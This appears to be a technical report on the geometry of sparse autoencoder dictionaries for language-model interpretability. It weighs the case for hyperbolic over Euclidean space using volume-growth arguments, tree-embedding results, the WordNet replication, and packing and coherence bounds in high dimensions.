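# Euclidean and Hyperbolic Geometry for Very Large Sparse Autoencoders

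## Sparse autoencoders and the case for changing their geometry

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break down the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few items from a long list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text, an apostrophe or a legal citation. The standard SAE works in Euclidean space, the flat space of school geometry. Hyperbolic space is curved so that the room around any point grows much faster with distance than in flat space, and researchers who work with tree-shaped data have favoured it for that reason since at least 2017. SAE dictionaries have meanwhile become very large, which raises the question of whether they would now work better in hyperbolic space.

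### Activations and superposition

For each token (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. One can picture it as an arrow from the origin in a space with one dimension per entry. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activation vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries.

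Individual neurons in a network are hard to interpret because many seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. Interpretability researchers usually call a concept stored this way a "feature". A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, so beyond n concepts some directions must overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that a measurement of one concept also picks up a little of every overlapping concept active at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues explain that superposition therefore helps a network only if each concept is absent from most inputs.

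In the smallest case, two concepts share a single dimension, with one pushing a number up and the other pushing it down. If the two rarely occur together, a positive value almost always means the first and a negative value the second. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, compare ways of reading such a number. With a rectifier (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero, the unexplained share of each concept's variance approaches zero as the concepts become rarer. Every purely linear reading leaves at least half of that variance unexplained.

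Researchers dispute whether trained networks work like this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit behind the estimate preliminary. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The argument for hyperbolic dictionaries assumes superposition, and if Cammarata is right, researchers have less need for SAEs in any geometry.

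### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. If superposition holds, x is roughly a sum of a few concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. These directions are unknown, so the SAE estimates them from many activation vectors. Its dictionary consists of m vectors d₁, d₂, …, dₘ, called atoms, each with n entries, and m is the width of the SAE. Each atom dⱼ has a latent zⱼ, a unit whose value is the amount of that atom used for the current input. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reserves the word "latent" for these units to avoid overloading "feature", which in this report means something the larger network may contain rather than a part of the SAE.

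Three formulas define the classic version:

Encoder: z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Decoder: x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The matrix W has one row per atom. The encoder takes the inner product of each row with x (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), adds an offset from b and sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each atom by its latent and sums the results, and many SAEs also add a constant vector. Cunningham and colleagues used the atoms themselves as the rows of W because they expected the direction that detects a concept to also define it.

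The loss has two terms. The first is the reconstruction error, which is the squared length of the part of x that the sum fails to reproduce. The second is a penalty on the total size of the latents, weighted by λ. Ideally, the loss would penalise the number of active latents instead. The classic SAE does not do this because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it gives gradient descent no signal, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The designers also fix the length of every atom at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty without changing the output, by halving every latent and doubling the length of every atom.

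Take an activation with three entries, x = (1, 2, 3), and a dictionary of four atoms:

| Atom | Vector | Inner product with x |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| d₂ | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| d₃ | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| d₄ | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 |

Let the rows of W equal the atoms, let b be zero, and keep only the two largest values, 3 and 2.2. The decoder then computes

x̂ = 3 · (0, 0, 1) + 2.2 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.32, 1.76, 3).

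The difference x − x̂ is (−0.32, 0.24, 0), and its squared length is 0.16. The squared length of x is 14, so using two of the four atoms leaves a squared error of about 1% of that.

The two discarded values are an example of interference. Atom d₄ overlaps with d₁ and d₂, so whatever lies along d₄ also contributes to their values. A decoder that used all four values would count the same material twice and return (2.32, 3.76, 3), far from x. Atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ with latents 1, 2 and 3 reconstruct x perfectly, but this takes three atoms, and the latents add up to 6 rather than 5.2. The classic loss is 6λ for this reconstruction and 0.16 + 5.2λ for the pair, so the pair has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.2. Which description of x is best therefore depends partly on how heavily the designer chooses to penalize latents.

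After training, researchers still have to find out what each latent responds to. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from sample texts, then tested how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other texts. Their SAE directions scored better on average than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers. A good score on such tests is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues point to SAEs that score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations even though their directions barely move from their random starting values.

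### The TopK rule and the growth in width

The example uses the TopK rule. A TopK SAE computes a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, so at most k atoms enter any reconstruction. The designer chooses k directly instead of tuning λ. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range for k. TopK also removes shrinkage, a side effect of the classic loss. That loss penalizes the size of latents as well as their presence, so it pushes them below their proper values even when a concept is present. A variant, BatchTopK, keeps an average of k latents per input across a batch, so a complicated input can use more than k and a simple one fewer.

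A small k does not limit the width. The main reason to build wider dictionaries is that, if a network stores far more concepts than it has dimensions, a dictionary with fewer atoms than concepts has to merge some concepts or leave them out. Cunningham and colleagues set the width as a multiple of the activation size. In one of their main comparisons the multiple was two, which gives 1,024 atoms for a 512-entry activation. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* describes a family of SAEs for the small language model GPT-2, ranging from 768 to nearly 100,000 atoms. According to *Feature Hedging*, SAEs now scale easily to millions of atoms. Dictionaries have therefore grown about a thousandfold or more, while each reconstruction still uses only tens or low hundreds of atoms.

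### Where the method is Euclidean

All the steps above rely on the space being flat. An atom is a direction in an ordinary vector space, an arrow of length 1 that stays the same wherever it is moved. The decoder scales these arrows and adds them tip to tail. The order does not matter, and an atom's contribution does not depend on the others in the sum. Curved spaces do not come with this kind of addition.

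The overlap between two arrows is their inner product. If both have length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The encoder uses inner products to compute the latents, and researchers use them to find atoms that are nearly duplicates. The coherence of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms. In the four-atom example, the coherence is 0.8, the absolute cosine between d₂ and d₄.

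Finally, the loss measures error as squared straight-line distance. A reconstruction that is off by 0.4 has an error of 0.16 whether the activation is near the origin or far from it, and whether the SAE has confused two breeds of dog or a dog with a car. The loss reflects how closely two concepts are related only to the extent that the network's activations already place related concepts near each other.

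Design choices like these affect what an SAE can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data they had structured themselves. Each type of SAE had built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and it failed to recover concepts that were arranged differently. This result is general rather than specific to curvature. Raj focuses on curvature in *What Hyperbolic Geometry Reveals About How LLMs Reason*, objecting that most interpretability work assumes Euclidean space from the start by using cosine similarities and flat projections, even though reasoning branches like a proof tree and trees embed poorly in flat space.

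### The argument for hyperbolic dictionaries

The geometric half of the argument is older than SAEs for language models. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017) describes hyperbolic space as a continuous version of a tree and notes that more complex hierarchies require more dimensions in flat space. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) gives the example closest to the worry about dictionaries, in which images are laid out on a flat sheet around a central one, with similar images close together. The number of images within a given distance in meaning grows exponentially with that distance, but the area of the sheet does not, "and so the images overlap". The argument about SAEs applies the same reasoning to atoms instead of images.

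1. Wide dictionaries show persistent faults. There are feature collisions, in which two concepts share one atom or have nearly parallel atoms; there are dead latents, which never or almost never activate; and some reconstruction error remains.
2. Concepts form hierarchies, and the hierarchies branch exponentially with depth. If every concept has five narrower ones beneath it, there are 25 concepts two levels down and nearly ten million ten levels down.
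3. Euclidean volume grows too slowly to hold such a hierarchy. It grows only as a power of the radius, so the lower branches have to crowd together.
4. Hyperbolic volume grows fast enough. Like the number of nodes in a tree, it grows exponentially, and each branch can have a region of its own.
5. Lack of room is what causes the faults in wide dictionaries.

Conclusion: the atoms of a very wide SAE should lie in hyperbolic space.

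The five premises need different kinds of support. How volume grows with radius can be proved, but whether Euclidean growth is "too slow" also depends on how many concepts there are and how many dimensions the network gives them. Collisions, dead latents and reconstruction error can be measured in existing dictionaries. The claim that concepts form trees could mean that people find a hierarchy in a subject or that a network's activations follow one. The argument needs the second, which does not follow from the first. The causal premise, that lack of room produces these faults, needs the most support. Someone could establish the other four and still have no reason to change the geometry, because a dictionary can have collisions and dead latents for other reasons, such as poor initialization or too strong a sparsity penalty. Testing the causal premise would require changing the geometry, holding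 the rest of the SAE fixed and checking whether the faults decrease.

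## The volume argument for hyperbolic space

Two premises of the argument are purely geometric. As distance from a point increases, the volume within that distance grows too slowly in flat space to hold a branching hierarchy, but fast enough in hyperbolic space. In a plane, or any space with only a few dimensions, the difference is very large and the mathematics is undisputed.

### Curvature and room

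Curvature describes how far a space departs from flatness, and it affects the circumference of circles. On a flat sheet, a circle's circumference is 2π (about 6.28) times its radius. On a globe, the equator is a circle centred on the North Pole. Its radius, measured along the surface, is a quarter of the way round the globe, so its circumference is only 4 times its radius. The globe has positive curvature, which makes circles shorter than flat ones of the same radius. Hyperbolic space has the same negative curvature everywhere, which makes circles longer.

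The amount of curvature is K = −1/s², where s is a length. A larger s gives a flatter space, as Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Large Language Models*, explain in their survey of language models built on this geometry. With s = 1, the usual choice, *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* gives the circumference of a circle of radius r in the hyperbolic plane as

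2π sinh r, where sinh r = (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2.

For small r, sinh r is almost equal to r, so a small patch of the hyperbolic plane looks flat. For large r, sinh r is about half of eʳ.

| Radius | Circumference in the flat plane | Circumference in the hyperbolic plane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 31 | 466 |
| 10 | 63 | about 69,000 |
| 15 | 94 | about 10.3 million |

In d dimensions, the volume of a flat ball of radius R is proportional to R^d, while the volume of a large hyperbolic ball is roughly proportional to e^((d−1)R). Increasing the radius by one unit therefore multiplies the hyperbolic volume by about e^(d−1), however large the ball already is. The same increase multiplies the flat volume by (1 + 1/R)^d, which falls towards 1 as R increases.

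A tree in which every node has b children has b times as many nodes at each new level. In d-dimensional hyperbolic space, volume grows at the same rate if the radius increases by ln b/(d − 1) per level. In flat space, the radius has to be multiplied by b^(1/d) at every level.

### A taxonomy with ten million leaves

If every concept in a taxonomy has 10 narrower concepts beneath it, there are 10⁷ leaves seven levels down. Placing them one unit apart around a circle requires a circumference of 10⁷ units. In the flat plane, the radius of that circle is 10⁷/(2π), or about 1.6 million. In the hyperbolic plane, sinh r has to equal that number, so the radius is about 15. An eighth level would raise the flat radius to about 16 million and the hyperbolic radius to about 17.3.

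Placing the leaves on a circle wastes space in the flat plane, because they could fill the inside as well. If each leaf gets one unit of area, a flat disc with a radius of about 1,800 holds them all. The hyperbolic radius stays at about 15, because almost all the area of a large hyperbolic disc lies near its rim, so the fairer comparison is between 1,800 and 15.

That is still a serious problem for the flat plane, because the layout should also keep each concept near its parent. With a radius of 1,800 and seven levels, the steps from the root to the farthest leaves average about 250 units, while neighbouring leaves are one unit apart even when they belong to different branches. In the hyperbolic plane, the average step is about two units.

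### Distances in the Poincaré ball

Computing with hyperbolic space requires coordinates. The Poincaré ball represents the whole of it as the inside of an ordinary ball of radius 1; in two dimensions, this is the Poincaré disk. The distance between points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²))),

where ‖u‖ is the ordinary distance of u from the centre and arcosh is the inverse of cosh x = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Near the edge, the factors in the denominator approach zero, so distances grow without limit. A point 0.9 of the way to the edge is 2.9 hyperbolic units from the centre. At 0.99 the distance is 5.3, and at 0.999 it is 7.6. The edge itself is infinitely far away. The ten million leaves from the example would all lie within a millionth of the edge.

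The formula also shows why hyperbolic space suits trees. In a tree, the only route between two siblings runs through their parent. Similarly, in hyperbolic space the direct route between two points is nearly as long as the route through the centre, however small the angle between them, provided they are far enough out. For two points at right angles as seen from the centre, each 0.9 of the way out, the direct route is 5.20 units long and the route through the centre is 5.89, a ratio of 88%. At 0.999 of the way out, the lengths are 14.51 and 15.20, a ratio of 95%. The direct route saves about 0.69 units in both cases, but this is a smaller share of the length when the points are farther out. In flat space the ratio would be 71% at any distance. *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings* (De Sa, Gu and colleagues, 2018) calls this tree-like behaviour the key property behind hyperbolic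 embeddings, which place items as points in hyperbolic space.

Flat space cannot preserve all the distances in a four-node tree made of a centre and three leaves. Each leaf is one step from the centre, so any two leaves are two steps apart. In flat space, two points at distance 1 from the centre are 2 apart only if they lie opposite each other, and three points cannot all be opposite one another in any number of dimensions. The best arrangement spaces the leaves 120 degrees apart around the centre, where each pair is 1.73 apart instead of 2.

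The mismatch is a case of distortion, the factor by which an embedding stretches some distances relative to others. A perfect embedding has distortion 1, and the lowest distortion possible here in flat space is about 1.15. As this kind of tree gains leaves, and the space has enough dimensions for them, the lowest possible distortion rises towards a limit of about 1.41. Deeper trees are harder to embed, but an imperfect flat embedding may still be usable.

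### Sarkar's construction

More room does not by itself guarantee that a tree fits. For the hyperbolic plane, a construction that Sarkar published in 2011 settles the matter. It places any finite tree there with distortion as close to 1 as one likes, and De Sa and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Choose a length τ for every edge of the tree. Put the root at the centre of the Poincaré disk and space its children evenly on a circle of hyperbolic radius τ.
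2. Pick a node that already has a place but whose children do not. Apply a reflection of the hyperbolic plane that moves this node to the centre. Such a reflection leaves every hyperbolic distance unchanged, and it carries the node's parent to some new point.
3. Space the children evenly on the circle of radius τ around the centre, treating the parent's direction as one of the positions already taken.
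4. Reflect everything back. The children are now exactly τ from their own parent.
5. Repeat until every node has a place.

The procedure involves no training, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Dividing the hyperbolic distances by τ gives approximate tree distances. Short edges leave room for shortcuts between branches, and long edges push the nodes out to where shortcuts save relatively little. De Sa and colleagues give a sufficient length for distortion of at most 1 + ε:

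τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(2D/π),

where D is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. Stretching a flat embedding in this way would achieve nothing, since it keeps all its proportions when it is enlarged.

Later work extends the construction to more dimensions. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) makes precise the claim that each branch can have its own region, by proving that sibling subtrees in the extended construction occupy separate cones with a uniform gap between them. A function of position can therefore distinguish the branches without changing sharply between nearby points.

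### The cost in precision

In the ten-million-leaf taxonomy, a node has at most 11 neighbours (10 children and a parent). For a distortion of at most 1.1, the formula gives an edge length of about 43, which puts the leaves about 300 units from the root. Reproducing all the tree's distances to within 10% therefore takes a radius about 20 times the earlier radius of 15, which was enough to keep the leaves apart.

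Coordinates at that distance are very hard to store. A point 300 units out in the Poincaré disk lies about 10⁻¹³⁰ from the edge. Storing that gap without rounding it to zero takes more than 400 bits per coordinate, whereas standard formats use 64 or fewer. De Sa and colleagues show that the number of bits grows in proportion to the length of the longest path in the tree, but only logarithmically with D. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no layout in the plane can avoid this growth. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Hyperbolic* (2022) also warns of numerical instability in trees with long paths.

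Extra dimensions help with part of the problem because a sphere has more well-separated directions than a circle, so a node's children can sit at wider angles and the edges can be shorter. De Sa and colleagues choose the directions with an error-correcting code, a set of binary strings that all differ from each other in many positions. For WordNet, a large database of English words, their planar layout needs almost 500 bits per coordinate, while a ten-dimensional layout needs 32. The benefit stops growing once the number of dimensions passes about ln D + 1, and extra dimensions do little for long chains with few branches. Their analysis therefore favours hyperbolic space most for short, bushy hierarchies. A taxonomy of concepts may well have that shape, but whether a network's own concepts do is an empirical question.

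### The WordNet results

The idea became popular in machine learning through *Poincaré Embeddings*, in which Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela of Facebook AI Research tested it on WordNet's nouns. WordNet links each noun to broader ones, for example "dog" to "mammal". Nickel and Kiela trained on the transitive closure, which links each noun to its immediate parent and all its more distant ancestors. The closure has 82,114 nouns and 743,241 links, according to *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018), which used the same data.

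Nickel and Kiela started the points near the centre of the ball and moved them by gradient descent, using only information about which nouns are linked. They expected general nouns to end up near the centre and specific ones near the edge, so a point's distance from the centre would reflect its level in the hierarchy. They used more than two dimensions partly because text can contain several hierarchies at once, which two dimensions cannot always represent.

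The test measured how well the links could be recovered from the distances. For each link, it ranked the correct noun by distance against all the unlinked ones. The main score, mean average precision (MAP), is 100% if linked nouns always come first. With five dimensions, the Poincaré embedding scored 82.3% and the Euclidean one scored 2.4%. With 200 dimensions, the Euclidean embedding scored only 16.8%, and the correct noun's average rank was 1,157, compared with 3.8 in the Poincaré embedding.

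The Euclidean results in this comparison are not reliable. Bansal and Benton reran it in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (2021), using the original code and choosing the learning rate separately for each geometry. The table gives MAP in percent.

| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, 2017 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
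| Euclidean, 2021 rerun | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Poincaré, 2017 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Poincaré, 2021 rerun | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

With 20 dimensions or fewer, hyperbolic space has as large an advantage as Nickel and Kiela reported. By 50 dimensions, that advantage is gone. MAP is nearly equal in the two geometries, and the average rank of the correct noun is better in Euclidean space (1.8) than in hyperbolic space (4.9).

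Bansal and Benton suspect that the original study confined its Euclidean points to a ball of radius 1, a limit that only the Poincaré ball requires. When they imposed the same limit, their scores fell to roughly the published ones. Raising the limit to 5 brought MAP to 92.3% in 100 dimensions. Nickel and Kiela have confirmed only that they used some form of regularization and that the code worked better without it.

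This outcome fits the growth laws well. Volume in flat space grows as R^d, so in 100 dimensions a ball of radius 5 has about 10⁷⁰ times the volume of a ball of radius 1. When d is large, a few extra units of radius can add a great deal of room. This is a problem for a theory about SAEs, because even the small Pythia model studied by Cunningham and colleagues has 512-dimensional activations.

Researchers still repeat the inflated comparison. Patil and colleagues cite Nickel and Kiela for the claim that a two-dimensional hyperbolic model captured the noun hierarchy better than a 200-dimensional Euclidean one. But the published WordNet comparison starts at five dimensions, and its Euclidean results are the ones that failed to replicate.

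De Sa and colleagues scored 98.9% on WordNet in only two dimensions by placing the nouns with their version of Sarkar's construction. Nickel and Kiela's trained embedding reached 87% with 200 dimensions, so training left much of the available room unused. *A Geometry-Aware Algorithm to Learn Hierarchical Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2024) reports that Nickel and Kiela's method does significantly worse when the data contain only the direct parent–child links, which leave each noun with far fewer correct answers.

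A model can also keep the space flat and represent each concept as a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, instead of a point. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (2025) does this for nouns and recovers WordNet's links better than both ten-dimensional hyperbolic embeddings and 128-dimensional Euclidean vectors.

### Crowding and margins

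The most explicit recent case against flat space comes from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning*. They study how close together the nodes at one level of a tree must be in flat space. Let the tree have N nodes at that level, let A be an upper limit on their distance from the root, and let δ be the smallest distance between any two of them. Their proof goes as follows:

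1. Draw a ball of radius δ/2 around each node. No two of these balls overlap, because no two nodes are closer than δ.
2. All the balls fit inside one large ball around the root with radius A + δ/2, which is at most 2A.
3. The small balls together cannot have more volume than the large one. In d dimensions this means N(δ/2)^d ≤ (2A)^d.
4. Rearranging gives δ ≤ 4A/N^(1/d).

In the ten-million-leaf taxonomy with edges of length 1, A is 7. By the bound, some pair of leaves in the plane must be less than 0.01 apart, although any two leaves are at least two steps apart in the tree. Keeping every pair at least one unit apart would require A to be at least 790. A flat embedding either stretches the edges or squeezes the nodes at each level together, which Chen and colleagues call the stretch–squeeze trade-off.

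The theorem assumes a fixed number of dimensions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding dimensions partly relieves the crowding. In this example, 24 dimensions are enough that the theorem no longer restricts the tree. The bound on δ is then 14.3, and two points in a ball of radius 7 can never be more than 14 apart.

Chen and colleagues then connect crowding to learning. Their model predicts that two nodes share an edge if the distance between them is below a cut-off. If linked nodes are at most 1 apart and unlinked nodes are at least 1.5 apart, the best cut-off is 1.25, which leaves a margin of 0.25 on each side. In general, the best margin is half the gap between the largest linked distance and the smallest unlinked one, divided by a scale constant in the model. Standard guarantees about performance on new data include a penalty inversely proportional to the margin, so halving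 the margin doubles the penalty.

The last step of the argument is the least secure. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap is larger in hyperbolic space, which would give a larger margin and a better guarantee. They cite low-distortion hyperbolic embeddings and their crowding theorem, but don't calculate the gap in either geometry. Where the theorem places no restriction, this reasoning doesn't support their conclusion. The comparison also assumes that the rest of the penalty, which measures how flexible the model is, is the same in both geometries. A larger margin improves the guarantee only if that assumption is at least roughly right.

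Their experiments use graphs and embeddings with 8 to 64 dimensions. On a disease-transmission network that is exactly a tree, they add one layer that maps a Euclidean model's output into hyperbolic space. This raises the model's score for predicting links from 89.9% to 97.5%, where 50% is chance. On Citeseer, a much less tree-like citation network, the same change lowers the score from 97.2% to 95.2%. Hyperbolic geometry seems to help when the data form a tree and to hurt slightly when they don't. None of the tests involves an SAE, which makes no predictions from distances between pairs of points.

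### From embeddings to dictionaries

Patil and colleagues extend the volume argument to language models in general. They argue that flat embeddings have limited capacity for large taxonomies and that hyperbolic space can represent them with fewer dimensions. The systems they survey change the geometry of the language model itself, but a hyperbolic SAE would have to work with the geometry of the model's existing activations.

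A 2025 series of LessWrong forum posts comes closer. It starts from variational SAEs, which treat latents as random variables and train them to stay close to a chosen probability distribution, called the prior. The series proposes priors that match how concepts are arranged in a language model. For hierarchical relations it suggests a hyperbolic prior, on the grounds that hyperbolic space represents tree distances naturally. The suggestion is brief and comes without an experiment. It is also more modest than a fully hyperbolic dictionary, because a prior governs the latents and does not determine whether the atoms should stay in flat space. *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, a later post in the series, proposes other ways to represent hierarchy, including a prior based on graphs or blocks of related concepts and the "Ladder SAE", which uses sparse layers of different resolution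 to separate broad concepts from narrow ones.

The full argument for hyperbolic dictionaries takes its geometry from Sarkar's construction and the growth laws, its most famous experiment from Nickel and Kiela, and its link to SAEs from the LessWrong series. None of these sources shows that a shortage of Euclidean volume causes dead latents or nearly parallel atoms, and the geometric results that most strongly favour hyperbolic space come from spaces with far fewer dimensions than a language model's activations.

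## How many concepts fit in a high-dimensional Euclidean space

Llama 2 7B and Llama-3.1-8B have activation vectors with 4,096 entries. In a space with that many dimensions, the volume argument barely applies. A dictionary is still limited by the overlap between its atoms and by the number of atoms active at once, but these limits tighten only slowly as the dictionary gets wider.

### Room in 4,096 dimensions

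Suppose each of N concepts needs a ball of radius r to itself, and all these balls have to fit inside one ball of radius R without overlapping. The packing argument that Chen and colleagues use for trees then requires R/r to be at least N^(1/d) in d dimensions. For ten million concepts this gives:

| Dimensions | Smallest R/r that volume allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3,162 |
| 10 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1.17 |
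| 4,096 | 1.004 |

With 4,096 dimensions the condition excludes nothing of interest, since two balls side by side already need R to be twice r.

SAE atoms differ only in direction, so the more useful question is how many directions can be nearly perpendicular to one another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard argument that random directions do well:

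1. Build each vector from d random signs, so that every entry is +1/√d or −1/√d. Its length is exactly 1.
2. The cosine between two such vectors is an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent terms, it exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2).
3. N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair at all exceeds ε is below N²e^(−dε²/2).
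4. As long as N is no more than e^(dε²/4), that probability is below 1, so at least one set of N vectors keeps every cosine within ε.

For d = 4,096 the formula in step 4 gives these counts:

| Largest cosine | Number of directions |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 28,000 |
| 0.15 | about 10 billion |
| 0.2 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |

A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of about 78 degrees. For a fixed limit on the cosine, doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions that fit, so the room in Euclidean space grows exponentially with the dimension rather than the radius. Small models have much less room. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70M, ten million random directions would have pairwise cosines of up to about 0.35.

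These directions also give a layout for the balls. If ten million centres lie at a distance of 1.51r from the origin, in directions whose pairwise cosines stay below 0.126, then any two centres are at least 2r apart, and a ball of radius 2.51r contains all the balls. For ten billion concepts, the enclosing radius is 2.53r.

The overlap a network can tolerate is harder to determine. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates it from token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent the vocabulary at a model's input. Guha sets the threshold at the average cosine between embeddings plus two standard deviations, reasoning that pairs above it, such as "cat" and "cats", are related and pairs below it overlap by accident. For Llama 2 7B, the threshold is 0.0645. Random vectors give only 277 directions at that tolerance. Guha then numerically adjusted sets of up to 32,000 vectors to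 reduce their largest cosine, fitted a formula to the results, and estimated a capacity of about 40 million directions.

The 40 million figure is rough. The same fit with one constant instead of four gives about 2 billion, and Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable because capacity depends exponentially on a heuristic tolerance. Guha's conclusion that training has packed the embeddings far better than chance doesn't follow, because the tolerance describes typical pairs while the formula limits the worst pair. The cosines between random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's measure would give random vectors a tolerance of 0.031, less than half of Llama's value. The numerical packing experiment is better evidence that optimized directions can pack better than random ones.

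### Coherence and unique sparse codes

The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how small the coherence of a dictionary can be. Take N unit vectors in d dimensions and square all N² of their inner products, including each vector's product with itself. The total is always at least N²/d. The N self-products account for N of it, and the remaining pairs have to supply the rest, so the largest cosine μ satisfies

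μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

When N is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.0156, for 4,096 dimensions. Increasing N from 100,000 to ten million atoms raises it only from 0.0153 to 0.0156.

A dictionary can reach this floor. Calderbank, Cameron, Kantor and Seidel (1997) constructed 2,049 sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions in this space, about 8.4 million directions in total. The cosine between any two directions from different sets is ±1/64. There is no evidence that gradient descent finds such an arrangement.

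Coherence matters because of a classical guarantee about sparse codes, meaning lists of which atoms to use and how much of each. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k atoms, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. Atoms with coherence μ can't cancel like this if (2k − 1)μ is below 1, because their overlaps are too small in total. The code is therefore unique whenever

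k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

With μ = 1/64 the right-hand side is 32.5, so even a dictionary at the Welch bound has this guarantee for at most 32 active atoms, the bottom of the range of 32 to 150 that Barez and colleagues give for TopK SAEs. Ten million random atoms have a coherence of about 0.125, so the guarantee covers at most four active atoms.

The guarantee is stricter than a flat dictionary needs in practice, because it has to hold for every possible input, including ones that never occur. Suppose 32 of ten million random atoms are active, each with a latent of 1, and take the inner product of every atom with their sum. In the worst case, an inactive atom has an overlap of +0.125 with each of the 32 active atoms, so its value is 4. Typically, the overlaps are smaller and have mixed signs, so they mostly cancel. The inactive atoms' values then have a standard deviation of about 0.09 around 0,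 and the largest is about 0.47. The active atoms' values have the same spread around 1, so TopK selects the right 32.

With 100 active atoms, the margin disappears. The spread is 0.16, the largest inactive value is about 0.83, and roughly six of the 100 atoms that TopK selects are wrong. Both calculations assume random atoms and equally strong concepts. TopK would start to miss weak concepts with fewer atoms active.

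### Guarantees for groups of atoms

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a few linear measurements, offers better guarantees because its conditions apply to groups of atoms rather than the worst pair. The central condition is the restricted isometry property. A dictionary D has this property if, for some small δ, ‖Dv‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖v‖² and (1 + δ)‖v‖² for every list of latents v with at most s nonzero entries. The weighted sum Dv is then about as long as v, so no small group of atoms comes close to cancelling.

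Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, need only the lower half of this condition, ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries, where γ is a positive constant. If two codes with k atoms each gave the same activation, their difference v would satisfy Dv = 0, so v would be zero and the codes would be identical. Assuming also that the data contain a rich variety of combinations, they prove that the dictionary is nearly determined, in that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many atoms on some input.

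Random dictionaries meet such conditions with high probability once d is at least a constant times k ln(N/k). With k = 100 and N = 10⁷, k ln(N/k) is about 1,150, so 4,096 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about 3.5. Checking these conditions exactly in a trained dictionary is computationally infeasible because there are too many groups to check.

The compressed-sensing guarantee assumes a decoding method that searches, for each input, for the code with the smallest sum of absolute latent values, but an SAE's encoder makes only a single pass. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions are needed to read each concept with one inner product. If k concepts are active, their overlaps can add up to k times the coherence, so to keep the error below a fixed tolerance, the coherence has to shrink in proportion to 1/k. By the random-direction count, that takes a number of dimensions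 proportional to k² ln N. Garg and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound and extend it to readouts that add an offset and an activation function, as an SAE encoder does.

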